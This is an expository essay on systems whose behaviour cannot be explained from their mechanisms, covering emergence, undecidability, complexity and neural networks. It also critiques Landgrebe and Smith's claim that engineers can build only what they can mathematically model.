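# Engineering systems whose behaviour cannot be mathematically explained from their mechanisms

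## What it means for behaviour to be explained by a mechanism

An engineered system is a collection of parts that people put together to do a job. The builders normally know what the parts are and how they act on one another, and can work out from that what the whole will do. Sometimes they can't. For example, the author of a dozen-line computer program may be unable to say whether it will ever stop. A trained neural network, the kind of program behind current artificial intelligence, consists of arithmetic on numbers that anyone with the file can read, yet its makers learn most of what it does by trying it out. Whether people can build such systems on purpose, and how much control and assurance they keep afterwards, depends a good deal on what "cannot be explained" means, and the phrase covers at least five different situations.

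A *mechanism* is the parts of a system together with the rules by which they act on one another. *Thinking about mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) made a similar definition standard in the philosophy of science, describing mechanisms as entities and activities organised to produce regular changes. The *overall behaviour* of a system is what the whole does over time or across all its inputs, not what one part does in one step. A *specification* is a precise statement of what the system must and must not do.

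A thermostat is a simple example. Its parts are a room, a heater and a switch, which turns the heater on when the room cools to 19 °C and off when it warms to 21 °C. Suppose the heater adds *h* degrees an hour, and the room loses *k* degrees an hour for each degree by which it is warmer than the outside air. If *T* is the temperature inside and *S* the temperature outside, then *T* changes by *h* − *k*(*T* − *S*) an hour with the heater on, and by −*k*(*T* − *S*) with it off. The specification might be that the room, once between 19 and 21 °C, stays there as long as the outside air is between −10 and 15 °C. With the heater off, the room always cools, because it is warmer than the outside air. With the heater on, it always warms, provided *h* is greater than 31*k*, the number of degrees an hour the room loses when it is 21 °C inside and −10 °C outside. So the temperature moves up and down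 between the two switching points for as long as the parts work. This algebra covers every outside temperature the specification allows, and it also shows how a weak heater would fail.

John Conway's Game of Life has a mechanism that is, if anything, simpler. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow one local rule. Each cell is alive or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. *More Really is Different* (Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues, 2008) points out that a single yes-or-no function of nine cells determines everything that happens on the grid, yet the grid is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting pattern it can carry out any computation a computer can. A few lines of algebra cannot describe what happens from every starting pattern.

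Some behaviour on the grid is easy to explain. The glider, a pattern of five cells, reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps, and anyone who knows this can predict its path across empty space without applying the rule again. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, give a test for when such a higher-level description works. Let *a* be the detailed state of the system, *E* one step of the detailed rules, Φ the map that discards detail, and *F* one step of the higher-level rules. The description works if Φ(*E*(*a*)) = *F*(Φ(*a*)), meaning that stepping forward and then summarising gives the same result as summarising and then stepping forward, at least approximately and within some stated range.

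The thermostat's algebra already relies on a description that passes the test, since it treats the air in the room as having one temperature. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, explains that this is safe because temperature is essentially the average kinetic energy of the particles, and for *N* particles it fluctuates by a fraction of only about 1/√*N*. With 10²² particles, that is one part in a hundred billion. Carroll and Parola add that some maps from a detailed description to a coarser one are simpler than others. A short formula turns particle speeds into a temperature, whereas a definition of "glider" is hardly shorter than a drawing of the cells.

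### Five senses of "not explicable"

When people say that nobody can explain a system's behaviour from its mechanism, they may mean any of the following.

- The mechanism does not determine the behaviour. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, nothing in a quantum random number generator fixes its next digit. Such behaviour is *undetermined*.
- No general procedure derives the behaviour. No single method settles, for every starting pattern in the Game of Life, whether a given shape will ever appear. Such a question is *undecidable*.
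- Only running the system yields the behaviour. A computer can always work out the millionth generation of a Game of Life pattern, but if the pattern is irregular enough, nobody knows a way that avoids going through the generations before it. Such behaviour has *no shortcut*.
- An explanation exists, but nobody could find it with feasible effort. A secret key of 256 bits accounts for every symbol a good cipher puts out, and an outsider might have to try some 10⁷⁷ keys to discover it. The output has an explanation but no *findable explanation*.
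- People have an explanation, but no person can follow it. A computer can check a billion-step proof that a chip multiplies correctly, and no engineer will ever read it. The chip has an explanation but no *readable explanation*.

Behaviour can be easy to describe even when the mechanism doesn't determine it. Someone who knows only that each random digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 can predict the share of ones in a million digits to within about a tenth of a percentage point, 95% of the time. A cipher's output is fully determined, but it looks just as random to an outsider. The cipher's owner can easily explain the output because they hold the key, so whether an explanation can be found depends partly on what the observer already knows.

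### Strong emergence

All five are easily confused with strong emergence, which is a more radical claim. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when the truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from the truths about the parts. (In weak emergence they do follow, but unexpectedly.) According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, strong emergentists usually hold that certain wholes have fundamentally new causal powers, which their components lack. Such powers would differ from quantum randomness because they would follow laws that apply only to the whole, whereas nothing determines the next digit of the random number generator.

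Philosophers disagree about whether anything fits the description. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case. Carroll and Parola object that if the mind were strongly emergent, the equations of physics would have to give wrong predictions for electrons inside a brain, which is conceivable but hard to reconcile with how well those equations work everywhere else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a "collapse" objection that if particles in the right arrangement produce a new power, we can attribute to the particles a hidden disposition to produce it, so the power is no longer new.

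Engineers can leave that argument unsettled because, whichever side is right, a digital computer is not an example. Designers build its circuits so that the present contents of memory, the program and the inputs determine the next contents of memory. If the computer had a power that its circuits did not determine, its output would differ from a step-by-step calculation of what the circuits do, and a technician would log the difference as a hardware fault. Chalmers's view of consciousness does not change this, since he separates an emergent quality from emergent behaviour, and a machine could have one without the other. Kim (2024) argues in *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?* that the same is true of neural networks, because the numbers in the network and the rules for combining them determine the output completely, except where engineers feed in randomness from a physical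 source.

Schmickl (2022) disagrees in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, using the Game of Life as an example. Schmickl argues that predictions about the whole grid can fail when they come from a model of individual cells, and that certain large-scale properties should count as strongly emergent because nobody can build a model that explains them in advance. This difficulty is real, but it concerns prediction. Applying the rule from the starting pattern always produces the large-scale properties, so they follow in principle from the parts. Schmickl's examples belong with undecidable questions and behaviour that can only be worked out step by step.

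### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The mathematics of undecidability goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936 and 1937. Its best-known case is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. The computer scientist Christopher Strachey recalled in "An impossible program", a letter to *The Computer Journal* (Strachey, 1965), that Turing once gave him a proof in a railway carriage that the problem is undecidable, and that he had never seen one in print.

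No checker can take any program *p* and any input *x*, always finish, and correctly report whether *p* halts on *x*. Suppose there were such a checker, *H*. We could then use it to write another program, *D*, that takes a program text *p* and runs *H* on the pair (*p*, *p*). If *H* reports "halts", *D* loops for ever, and if *H* reports "does not halt", *D* stops at once. When *D* runs on its own text, it therefore loops for ever if *H* reports that it halts, and halts if *H* reports that it does not. *H* is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

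Turing's proof rules out a single procedure that correctly decides whether every program halts. Each particular program still either halts or does not, and engineers can often prove which. For example, they have tools that establish that particular Windows device-driver routines always return. Some individual cases do resist proof, for a reason that Gu and colleagues credit to the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. If every case had a proof, a computer could go through all possible proofs in order until it reached the right one, and that would be the procedure Turing ruled out. So for any sound axioms mathematicians choose, some program runs for ever, but no proof from those axioms shows that it does.

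The proof also assumes unlimited memory. A machine with *n* two-state memory cells and no outside input has at most 2ⁿ states, so after 2ⁿ steps it has either stopped or returned to an earlier state and begun to repeat. Whether a real computer halts is therefore decidable in principle, by running it for that many steps. But with a million cells, 2ⁿ has about 300,000 digits, so the question can still be *intractable*, meaning that the answer needs more computation than anyone could supply. For an engineer, this is in practice much the same as being undecidable.

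*Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) extended the undecidability of the halting problem to nearly all the properties of programs a user would care about. Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial property of what a program computes, meaning the relation between its inputs and its outputs, is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Squaring the input is one example. Given any program *a* and input *i*, we can write a new program that first runs *a* on *i*, ignores the result, and then returns the square of the number the user typed in. This new program squares its input if and only if *a* halts on *i*, so a perfect detector of squaring programs would solve the halting problem. The same argument applies to properties such as "never outputs a dangerous command" or "agrees with the specification".

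The theorem has three limits that matter to engineers. First, it concerns only the function a program computes, so questions about the program's text, such as whether it contains a loop, or about the first thousand steps of a run remain decidable. Second, it concerns all programs that can be written in a general-purpose language, but a team can choose to write only programs of a restricted form, or refuse any program that arrives without a proof. Third, it rules out a checker that always gives the right answer, but still allows one that sometimes rejects a good program and never passes a bad one.

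Gu and colleagues applied the theorem to physics using the Ising lattice, a standard model of a magnet in which each atomic spin on a grid interacts only with its neighbours. They showed how to choose a repeating pattern of interactions so that the lowest-energy arrangement of the spins encodes, layer by layer, the history of a cellular automaton. They then added blocks of spins that magnify the automaton's live cells, so that the magnetisation of the whole lattice depends on the long-run share of cells alive. That share is undecidable for universal automata, so no procedure can calculate the magnetisation of every such lattice from its interactions, even though the interactions are completely known. Gu and colleagues concede that the result needs infinite lattices, but reply that physicists need infinite idealisations to understand real magnets. This is a fair point about understanding,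 but it does not show that the magnetisation of any finite magnet is impossible to calculate.

### What makes a question intractable

For finite machines, the useful theory is computational complexity, which studies the resources a computation needs. Computer scientists classify yes-or-no questions by how the number of steps needed to answer them grows with the input size *n*. They consider a question manageable if this number grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, and they call the class of such questions P.

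The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short *certificate*, which is evidence that a machine can check in polynomial time. The class coNP contains those for which every "no" has one. Consider a circuit with *n* input switches and a warning lamp that should never light. "Does some setting of the switches light the lamp?" is in NP, because a single setting that lights the lamp proves the answer is yes. "Does the lamp stay dark on every setting?" is in coNP, because the same setting proves the answer is no. It is not clear what short evidence would prove that the lamp always stays dark. The obvious method is to try all 2ⁿ settings, which for 300 switches means about 10⁹⁰ trials, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

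P lies inside both NP and coNP. Whether P equals NP and whether NP equals coNP are open questions, though most specialists expect both answers to be no. If NP and coNP differ, then for any format of quickly checkable safety proofs, some safe circuits will have only impractically long proofs. These limits concern the worst case. Programs that search for bad settings routinely handle industrial circuits with far more than 300 switches, because circuits people design tend to have structure that a search can exploit.

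### Neural networks and how training sets their weights

A neural network is a long calculation that repeats one small step. An artificial neuron takes some numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products and one more number, the *bias*, and applies a simple fixed function to the total. A common function keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. With inputs 1 and 2, weights 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 2, the total is 0.5 − 2 + 2 = 0.5, which is positive, so the neuron outputs 0.5. Engineers arrange neurons in layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Large networks have many billions of weights.

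Training sets those weights, which start out more or less random. For each example, the training program measures the error in the output with a formula that the engineers chose. It then uses calculus to work out how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. Suppose the right answer for the neuron above was 1, and the error is the square of the difference, 0.25. The rates of change of the error are −1 for the first weight, −2 for the second and −1 for the bias. Subtracting 0.05 times each rate gives weights of 0.55 and −0.9 and a bias of 2.05. The output is now 0.8 and the error is 0.04. Training a large network repeats this over an enormous number of examples.

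The mechanism of a trained network can therefore be inspected completely. Kim concludes that what such a network can do is "reductively explainable", since each layer's arithmetic determines the next. That is right if a list of all the multiplications counts as an explanation, but this is a weak standard. Kim's own account of the "black box" is that people lack insight into how the numbers and operations translate into meaning, and a list of operations does not provide that insight. An engineer cannot tell from the list which features of an image or a sentence affected the output, or what the network will do with an input unlike any in its training. Only research on actual networks can settle whether a better explanation can be found and, if so, whether people could read it.

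### What it means to build such a system deliberately

Training also shows that the word "deliberately" is ambiguous. An engineer may choose the behaviour, stating in advance what the system should do and then arranging parts to do it, as with the thermostat. Or the engineer may choose only a process, such as a training run or an automated search through designs, and accept the result. Some writers would call only the first engineering, because they think people can engineer only what they can model. Neural networks fall between the two. Their makers choose the examples and the measure of error, which determine much of the behaviour on inputs like the examples, and leave the weights and the behaviour on all other inputs to the training process.

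Designing a system to produce a chosen behaviour is hard when the system has many parts that follow local rules. In *Ten Questions about Emergence*, Fromm treats finding local rules that generate a chosen global behaviour as the central problem of the field. Going from rules to behaviour is comparatively easy because a designer can simulate the rules, but going the other way means searching through possible rules, and their number grows rapidly with the size of the neighbourhood. A one-dimensional cellular automaton in which each cell responds to itself and its two neighbours has 256 possible rules, few enough to try them all. For rules on a block of nine cells, as in the Game of Life, there are 2⁵¹², or roughly 10¹⁵⁴. Fromm suggests guessing local rules from the desired behaviour, simulating them, and refining the guess repeatedly. He acknowledges that even a mature version of this method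 may leave some properties of the finished system uncertain.

### Universal and statistical guarantees

How a builder came to know the result determines what the builder can promise about it. A *universal guarantee* is a proof that a system meets its specification on every permitted input. The inequality *h* > 31*k* gives such a guarantee for the thermostat. The proof applies to the mechanism as the engineer has written it down, so the guarantee no longer holds if the real switch sticks or someone leaves a window open.

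A *statistical guarantee* is an upper limit on how often a system fails, with a stated confidence and under stated conditions of use. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, its maker can claim with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand uses, because a system that failed exactly that often would pass all 3,000 tests only about 5% of the time. The claim holds only if the tests resemble actual use. It also gives no protection against a particular rare input. A circuit with 300 switches and one disastrous setting would almost certainly pass random tests for longer than the universe has existed, but anyone who knew that setting could make it fail at once. The tester doesn't need to know anything about the mechanism, so the 3,000 tests support the same claim for a thermostat as for a neural network that nobody can explain.

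## The argument that engineers can build only what they can model

Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think that people can engineer only what they can model mathematically. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), they use this idea to argue that a machine with human-level general intelligence is impossible. Such a machine would have to emulate the brain, which would require a mathematical model that predicts what the brain does. But the brain is a complex system, they argue, and complex systems have no such model. In 2024 the journal *Cosmos + Taxis* published a set of essays on the book, with a reply from Landgrebe and Smith.

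Their conclusion about intelligence depends on a more general argument about engineering:

1. To make an artefact that meets given requirements, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour well enough to show that it will meet them.
2. No complex system has such a model.
3. Engineers therefore cannot make a complex system to requirements, and everything they do make is a "logic system".

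If this is right, engineers might still produce an inexplicable system by accident, but never one that does a job they chose in advance.

### Logic systems and complex systems

A logic system is roughly what most people would call a machine. Landgrebe and Smith (2021) write in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* that a fixed list of variables describes such a system, so its phase space, the space of all the states it could be in, never changes. The system is also ergodic, meaning that in the long run it spends time in each region of that space in proportion to the region's size. It works in much the same way wherever it is. Their examples include a steam engine, a car, and the solar system if we consider only gravity.

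The book lists seven distinguishing features of complex systems, which the philosopher Jonathan Simon summarises in a review (Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*). Each feature can be found in ordinary technology.

| Mark | Meaning | Example from technology |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Parts come and go, and new kinds of parts and interactions appear | The web |
| Element-dependent interactions | Different kinds of parts play different roles, which can change | Computers on a network that send, receive or relay |
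| Force overlay | All four basic forces of physics act together | A nuclear reactor |
| Non-ergodicity | Averages over the possible states do not predict the system's path through them | A hard disk, whose magnetised spots stay as they are for years |
| Drivenness | Energy from outside keeps the system from settling down | Any running engine |
| Context-dependence | The boundary between system and surroundings keeps moving | A mobile phone network |
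| Chaos | Small differences at the start grow into large ones | A pendulum that hangs from another pendulum |

In their reply to the critics, Landgrebe and Smith say that any one of these marks is enough to make a system complex. They class a nuclear reactor as a logic system while it is under control and as a complex system when it gets out of control. They call ChatGPT complicated, because its algorithm has an enormous number of parameters, but not complex, because a fixed computation produces every response.

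### Whether engineering needs a predictive model

Landgrebe and Smith expect the objection that engineers often work by trial and error. They answer that if a device made this way works, then a mathematical model of it, accurate to about the measurement error, either exists or could be built. But a model that could be built later doesn't help the person making the device. Masons built stone vaults for centuries before anyone could calculate the forces in them.

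They answer that every neural network is identical with some algorithm, which for the language model GPT-3 has about 175 billion parameters. But that algorithm only restates the network's operations, so an engineer can't tell from it whether the network will meet a requirement. In *Certifiable AI*, Landgrebe (2022) even states that nobody can determine how deep neural networks work, because no causal model can capture the interactions among their millions or billions of terms. So at least one of the two authors accepts that people build systems whose behaviour nobody can explain, although the theory classes them as logic systems.

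The most important concession came in the exchange with two other critics. Schulz and Hastings, in *What is a machine?* (2024), took the book to mean that engineers must know and intend a machine's outputs, and must have a mathematical model that predicts and verifies its behaviour in any situation. Landgrebe and Smith reject this reading. A machine needs a testing scheme, they reply, but the scheme need not be mathematical. Their example is a car or an aeroplane slowing down through the friction of its tyres, for which they say no mathematical model exists. (Tyre engineers do have formulas for grip, but they fit them to measurements instead of deriving them from the properties of rubber and road.)

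This gives up the claim that engineering needs a predictive model. Engineers may be able to build a complex system to requirements without one, provided that they can test it. They lose the universal guarantee, because without a model they cannot prove that the system will behave as required on every input, but they can still have a statistical guarantee. *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous reader's review of the book on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar point, half in jest. The reviewer remarks that people build things they don't understand all the time, so the arguments may count against formal safety guarantees for intelligent machines rather than against the machines themselves.

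Landgrebe and Smith could still appeal to another claim from their 2021 paper, that data from a non-ergodic system are never representative of what it will do. A system that keeps changing might pass 3,000 tests today and fail next month. This is a good reason to distrust old tests, but its importance depends on how fast the system changes. Tyres, for example, change as they wear, so drivers check the tread and replace worn tyres.

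Schulz and Hastings also mention DishBrain, a dish of about 800,000 living human nerve cells that learned to play the video game Pong through artificial feedback. Landgrebe and Smith hold that living things have all seven marks of complexity, and nobody has a model that predicts in detail what such cells will do. The experimenters chose a behaviour, arranged the feedback and measured the result. A defender of the argument could say that they engineered only the electronics around the cells, because they didn't make the cells themselves. But engineers rarely make all their materials, and the experimenters were aiming for a behaviour of the cells.

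### Whether complex systems resist every model

The claim that complex systems have no predictive model is better supported. A mathematical model describes a fixed list of variables, so it stops applying when the system acquires new ones. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of a self-driving car, which may meet a flock of birds flying low over the road just as a child runs out after a ball. They also argue that training on past data cannot solve this problem if the data are unrepresentative. In a chaotic system, prediction errors grow exponentially. If they double every day, measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately extends a forecast by only ten days, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand.

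Landgrebe and Smith class the modelling of complex systems as impossible for purely mathematical reasons, like a general solution to the halting problem. They distinguish this from what present technology cannot do and what the laws of physics forbid. Their later essay for general readers, *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics*, argues that models rely on regularities and that, since most systems do not behave regularly, predictive models will only ever cover small portions of reality.

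Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that "no known model" does not mean "no possible model". Turing proved that a perfect halting checker is impossible by assuming that one exists and deriving a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith derive no contradiction from assuming that someone has a model of a complex system. They go through the known mathematical methods and find each inadequate, which is evidence about the known methods. In their book, they argue that a new method would require a discovery even more far-reaching than calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought it would never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and asks whether physicists before Newton might have said the same about physics.

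Rapaport is right that this is not a proof, but there is a stronger argument for part of the claim. Simon (2024) points out in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* that some questions about complex dynamical systems are known to be undecidable, so no future mathematics will provide a general method for answering them. But Simon adds that engineers may not have to answer these questions.

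Rapaport also argues that an imperfect model may be good enough. A self-driving car, for example, might only have to be as safe as a human driver. Landgrebe and Smith reply that they never asked for perfection, and their book's definitions support them. As Simon reports, the book calls a model "adequate" if engineers can use it to make something that satisfies the requirements, and it allows any deviation that makes no difference to those requirements. They say their complaint is that nobody knows how to emulate even a parrot's intelligence at any level of exactness.

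But this definition makes the impossibility claim much harder to establish. If a model only has to suit the requirement, then someone who says that complex systems have no adequate model must show that no model could suit any requirement anyone might set. Simon gives an example from spaceflight. There is no general formula for the motion of three or more bodies under gravity, and their orbits can be chaotic. Yet NASA steered its DART spacecraft into an asteroid 160 metres across, some 7 million miles away, and changed the asteroid's course. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that they count the solar system, as far as gravity goes, as a logic system. The weather is a better test because they agree that it is complex. Fromm, in *On Engineering and Emergence* (2006), observes that people can predict it well for the next day and roughly for each season, but not very well in between. This is enough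 for many purposes. Someone choosing a heater for a house, for example, needs to know how cold the winters get, but not the temperature on a particular day in February.

### What the word "complex" means

Rapaport suspects that complex systems are impossible to model "almost by definition". At one point the book describes them as systems that nobody can model in a way that gives predictions reliable enough for technology. This definition makes it trivially true that complex systems lack the kind of model engineers need. The conclusion then only repeats the claim that engineering needs a model, and we learn nothing about which systems are complex.

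The seven marks give the word an independent meaning, so the conclusion becomes informative, but it also becomes false as it stands. If one mark is enough, every running engine is a complex system, because outside energy drives it. Landgrebe and Smith avoid this by looking only at a machine's main function. In their 2021 paper, a steam engine is a logic system when we consider how it does its job, and a complex system when we also consider the dissipation of energy in its boiler. (Even the pistons fit the definition badly. A piston at steady speed repeats one cycle of positions and velocities, and never visits the rest of its phase space, so it is not ergodic in the sense the authors give.)

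The same reasoning explains the reactor. Its designers intended only the controlled behaviour, but the machine they built can also behave uncontrollably, with the same parts and under the same physical laws. So engineers do make complex systems. The argument shows only that engineers need the behaviour they rely on to be regular enough, which hardly anyone would deny.

The marks also fail to identify which systems are hard to predict. Simon's counterexample is the Game of Life, which has a simple rule and runs on an ordinary computer, yet people have to run it to find out what it will do. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a logic system can produce output resembling that of a complex system without being complex itself. They compare the game to Penrose's tiling, a pattern that never repeats although a logic system constructs it. They have a point, because the grid lacks most of the marks. Its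 cells are all alike, its rule never changes, and nothing comes in from outside. But undecidability results for cellular automata show that no general method can predict what the grid will do. The Game of Life is therefore harder to predict than a steam engine, which has more of the marks but is predictable in the ways that matter to its users. An engineer who knows only that a device is a logic system still doesn't know whether anyone can predict its behaviour.

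The book also argues that a program can model only logic systems, because whatever a computer runs is a process of the computer, which is itself a logic system. Simon answers that this confuses two kinds of model, replicas and descriptions, and that only a replica has to share the nature of the thing it models. A weather program, for example, models the weather even though it is a process in a set of chips.

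Simon also doubts that neural networks clearly belong among the logic systems. The weights keep changing during training, and the process can get stuck at one of many stopping points, so it is not ergodic. It can also be chaotic, or nearly so, when a small difference determines where it stops. Landgrebe and Smith's description of ChatGPT as a fixed computation fits a finished network but leaves out the training that produced it.

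### Machines that evolve

Schulz and Hastings challenge the argument by questioning what a machine is. They define it as a thing with specialised parts that uses energy when it runs, serves a purpose, and is either an artefact or descended from one. Engineers could then, in principle, build machines that copy themselves with small errors and let them evolve by natural selection. To show that this is conceivable, Schulz and Hastings imagine an ancient civilisation of inorganic beings that makes simple living cells. Some of these cells drift to Earth and evolve into human beings, who would count as machines under the definition. Schulz and Hastings consider the story highly improbable, but they note that space engineers already discuss self-replicating machines and treat evolution among them as a risk to prevent.

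Landgrebe and Smith reply that this is close to science fiction, and that no machine can evolve, because engineers always design machines using a model whose phase space is constant. They assume that engineers build only what they have modelled, which is the point in dispute. They make a better case in the 2021 paper, arguing that nobody knows how to reproduce the pressures of natural evolution outside highly artificial conditions such as a Petri dish. Schulz and Hastings give no evidence that anyone does.

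A more limited kind of evolution is enough to test the claim about engineering, though. Engineers already use programs that vary and select circuit designs, and some of the resulting circuits work in ways the engineers could not at first explain. These programs usually search a fixed space of possible designs, so this isn't the open-ended process that Schulz and Hastings have in mind. But the engineers still state a requirement in advance and get a device that meets it, without first having a model of how it works.

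### Language models and novelty

In the 2021 paper, Landgrebe and Smith predict from their theory that trained systems "do not generalise" and cannot cope with data that occur rarely or never in the training set. In the reply to their critics, they apply this to ChatGPT, which they say can respond only to prompts about the contents of its training material. They do not expect this to change.

Results since 2021 contradict the paper. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published by Understanding AI, reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the language model Claude. No training text can have contained that proof. The 2021 paper attributes the success of the Go program AlphaGo to the game's narrow, rule-bound setting, and its authors might explain the proof the same way, since mathematics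 also has fixed rules. But AI systems have also done well in less orderly settings. Downtown San Francisco, the paper's example of a place where traffic is too erratic for a self-driving car to learn, has had paid rides in driverless taxis since 2023.

Landgrebe and Smith had inferred the limit from the fact that a neural network is a fixed computation, but that fact turned out to be very little help in predicting which new inputs a network could handle.

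### How engineers draw the distinction

Engineers have discussed the same problem with less interest in proving anything impossible. Ottino (2004), in *Engineering complex systems*, calls a system complicated if people can understand its pieces in isolation and reassemble the whole from them. An elaborate mechanical watch, with about a thousand parts, is complicated. Its parts work together to perform a function, one key defect may stop it, and it doesn't adapt. A complex system, by contrast, adapts and organises itself without a central authority. Taking it apart may give no clue to how the whole behaves. Ottino's examples include ecosystems, the web and the American power grid. Engineers developed the components of the last two without planning how they would all connect.

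Landgrebe and Smith might accept the web as a complex system, since nobody built it to meet overall requirements. The power grid is a harder case for them because it also grew piecemeal, yet its operators make it meet strict requirements every day, such as a nearly constant frequency.

A trained neural network falls between Ottino's two categories. Its weights stay fixed after training, so like the watch it doesn't adapt. But a watchmaker who understands each wheel and spring can work out how the watch keeps time, while a person who understands the arithmetic of each neuron still doesn't know what the network will do. Describing ChatGPT as "complicated but not complex" is therefore correct in that it doesn't adapt, but misleadingly suggests that its behaviour can be explained from its parts.

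Ottino associates engineering with purpose and complexity with adaptation, and sees both as relevant to questions of robustness and failure. Many systems that organise themselves for the best performance also risk ruin. Ottino cites an argument that engineers can remove the likelihood of total ruin with only a minor loss of performance. Ottino also asks whether people could guide systems that design themselves, and points to biology, where the surroundings can shape a function without a rigid blueprint. Ottino doubts that complex systems have laws like those of physics, but expects engineers to find useful relationships with caveats, comparable to the ideal gas law.

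Fromm holds that there is no formal procedure for finding local rules that produce a chosen overall behaviour. The ordinary scientific method still works, in Fromm's view, because the engineer can treat the artificial system as a small universe with its own laws and experiment on it. Fromm compares the task to finding a short rule that generates a given fractal image. This is so hard that people nicknamed one solution the "graduate student algorithm", which consists of locking a student in a room with a computer until the student has finished.

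The method has had successes. John von Neumann designed a cellular automaton containing a pattern that reproduces itself, using cells with 29 possible states, and Edgar Codd later did the same with eight. According to Arthur Burks, whom Fromm quotes, both chose some elementary behaviours as sub-goals, which they meant to combine into larger units, and then defined the local rule step by step to produce them. Codd backtracked whenever a partial rule had undesirable consequences. Von Neumann worked mostly on paper and checked a few cases by hand, while Codd had a computer to help. Both designers chose the overall behaviour in advance and could explain how the rule produced it, because each unit had a known function.

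Evolutionary search needs no such designer. A program generates and scores candidates without needing a person in each round. But, as Fromm notes, people sometimes cannot understand why the winning candidate is the best or how it works. The engineer can therefore choose, to some extent, how explicable the result will be. Working through sub-goals takes a lot of human effort and may never succeed, but it yields a system that its maker understands. Automated search avoids that effort but may produce a working system that its maker cannot explain.

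Fromm thinks it makes sense to engineer such systems, by any method, only if people can predict how unpredictable the systems will be. They should know what kinds of behaviour can appear, even if they don't know when or where. Fromm sees simulation as the only major way to get that knowledge from the local rules.

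## Systems whose behaviour cannot be worked out without running them

Fromm recommends simulating a system to find out what it can do, but a simulation covers only the steps that someone runs. A system that has behaved well for a million steps may still fail at the next one. For some systems, no other method can replace running them, and people know how to design such systems, usually by building a computer out of the system's parts. Predicting what the system will eventually do can then amount to determining whether a program halts, which is undecidable.

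In 1990, while a graduate student at Cornell University, Cris Moore designed such a system with a single moving part. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) compares it to a pinball machine. A ball bounces between curved bumpers in a box, and the endless digits of its starting position serve as a computer's memory. The bounces shift and change the digits as the steps of a program would, and the ball leaves the box only if the program halts. So no procedure can tell, for every arrangement of bumpers and every starting position, whether the ball will get out. Forecasts of a chaotic system fail because forecasters never know its starting state exactly, but even somebody who knew every digit of the ball's position would have no general method for predicting whether it gets out.

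### A magnet that contains a computer

Gu and colleagues built their computer into the Ising lattice, a grid of spins that physicists use to model a magnet. Each spin is 0 or 1. An arrangement's energy is a sum of terms for single spins and for pairs of neighbours, and the designer chooses how much each term raises or lowers the energy. The arrangement with the lowest energy is the *ground state*, and a magnet tends towards this state as it cools.

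A designer can choose the terms so that the ground state carries out logic. Gu and Perales (2012), in *Encoding Universal Computation in the Ground States of Ising Lattices*, simplified the original building blocks. They showed that three spins *a*, *b* and *c* are enough for a NAND gate, whose output is 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. One energy that works is

3 + *ab* + 2*ac* + 2*bc* − 2*a* − 2*b* − 3*c*.

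If *a* and *b* are both 1, this energy is 0 when *c* is 0 and 1 when *c* is 1. For any other *a* and *b*, it is 0 when *c* is 1 and higher when *c* is 0. So in the ground state, *c* is always the NAND of *a* and *b*. Two spins with the energy *a* + *b* − 2*ab* act as a wire, because this energy is lowest when they are equal. NAND gates and wires are enough to build any logic circuit. Wires in a flat lattice cannot cross, so where two would meet, a small block of gates swaps their values.

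The automaton is a row of cells, and each cell's next state depends on its own current state and those of its two neighbours. For every cell at every step, the lattice has a block of spins that computes the new state from the three old ones. Three cells need this result at the next step, so another block makes three copies, and swapping blocks move the copies into place. The same blocks repeat across and down the lattice. A magnetic field along the top edge holds the first row of spins in the starting pattern. In the ground state every block has the correct output, so each layer shows the automaton one step later than the layer above.

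Most of the spins in this picture are wiring, so the magnetisation (the share of all spins that are 1) would reveal little about the cells. Gu and colleagues therefore replace the copying blocks with "magnifier" blocks. A magnifier makes the same three copies, but it also has a large interior whose spins are all 1 if the cell is alive and all 0 if it is dead. If the magnifiers are big enough, they contain nearly all the spins in the lattice, so the magnetisation nearly equals the share of cells that are alive, averaged over the whole history. Gu and colleagues call this average the automaton's "prosperity".

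Suppose a procedure could calculate the magnetisation of every such lattice from its interactions and the field along its edge. It could then determine, for every automaton, whether its prosperity is below one half. But an automaton that works as a computer can end a computation by sending out gliders that set off unlimited growth, so its prosperity depends on the result of the computation. (The paper only sketches this link between results and growth.) A procedure that could always find the magnetisation would therefore decide questions known to be undecidable. Other magnifiers make other properties undecidable. One kind has either stripes or no stripes in its interior, which makes the correlations between distant spins undecidable. Another contains spins that can point either way without changing the energy, which makes the number of ground states undecidable.

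This magnet's designers know what every block is for and can explain exactly how the lattice works, but they have no general way to answer one question about it. A system can therefore be explained clearly and still have undecidable behaviour.

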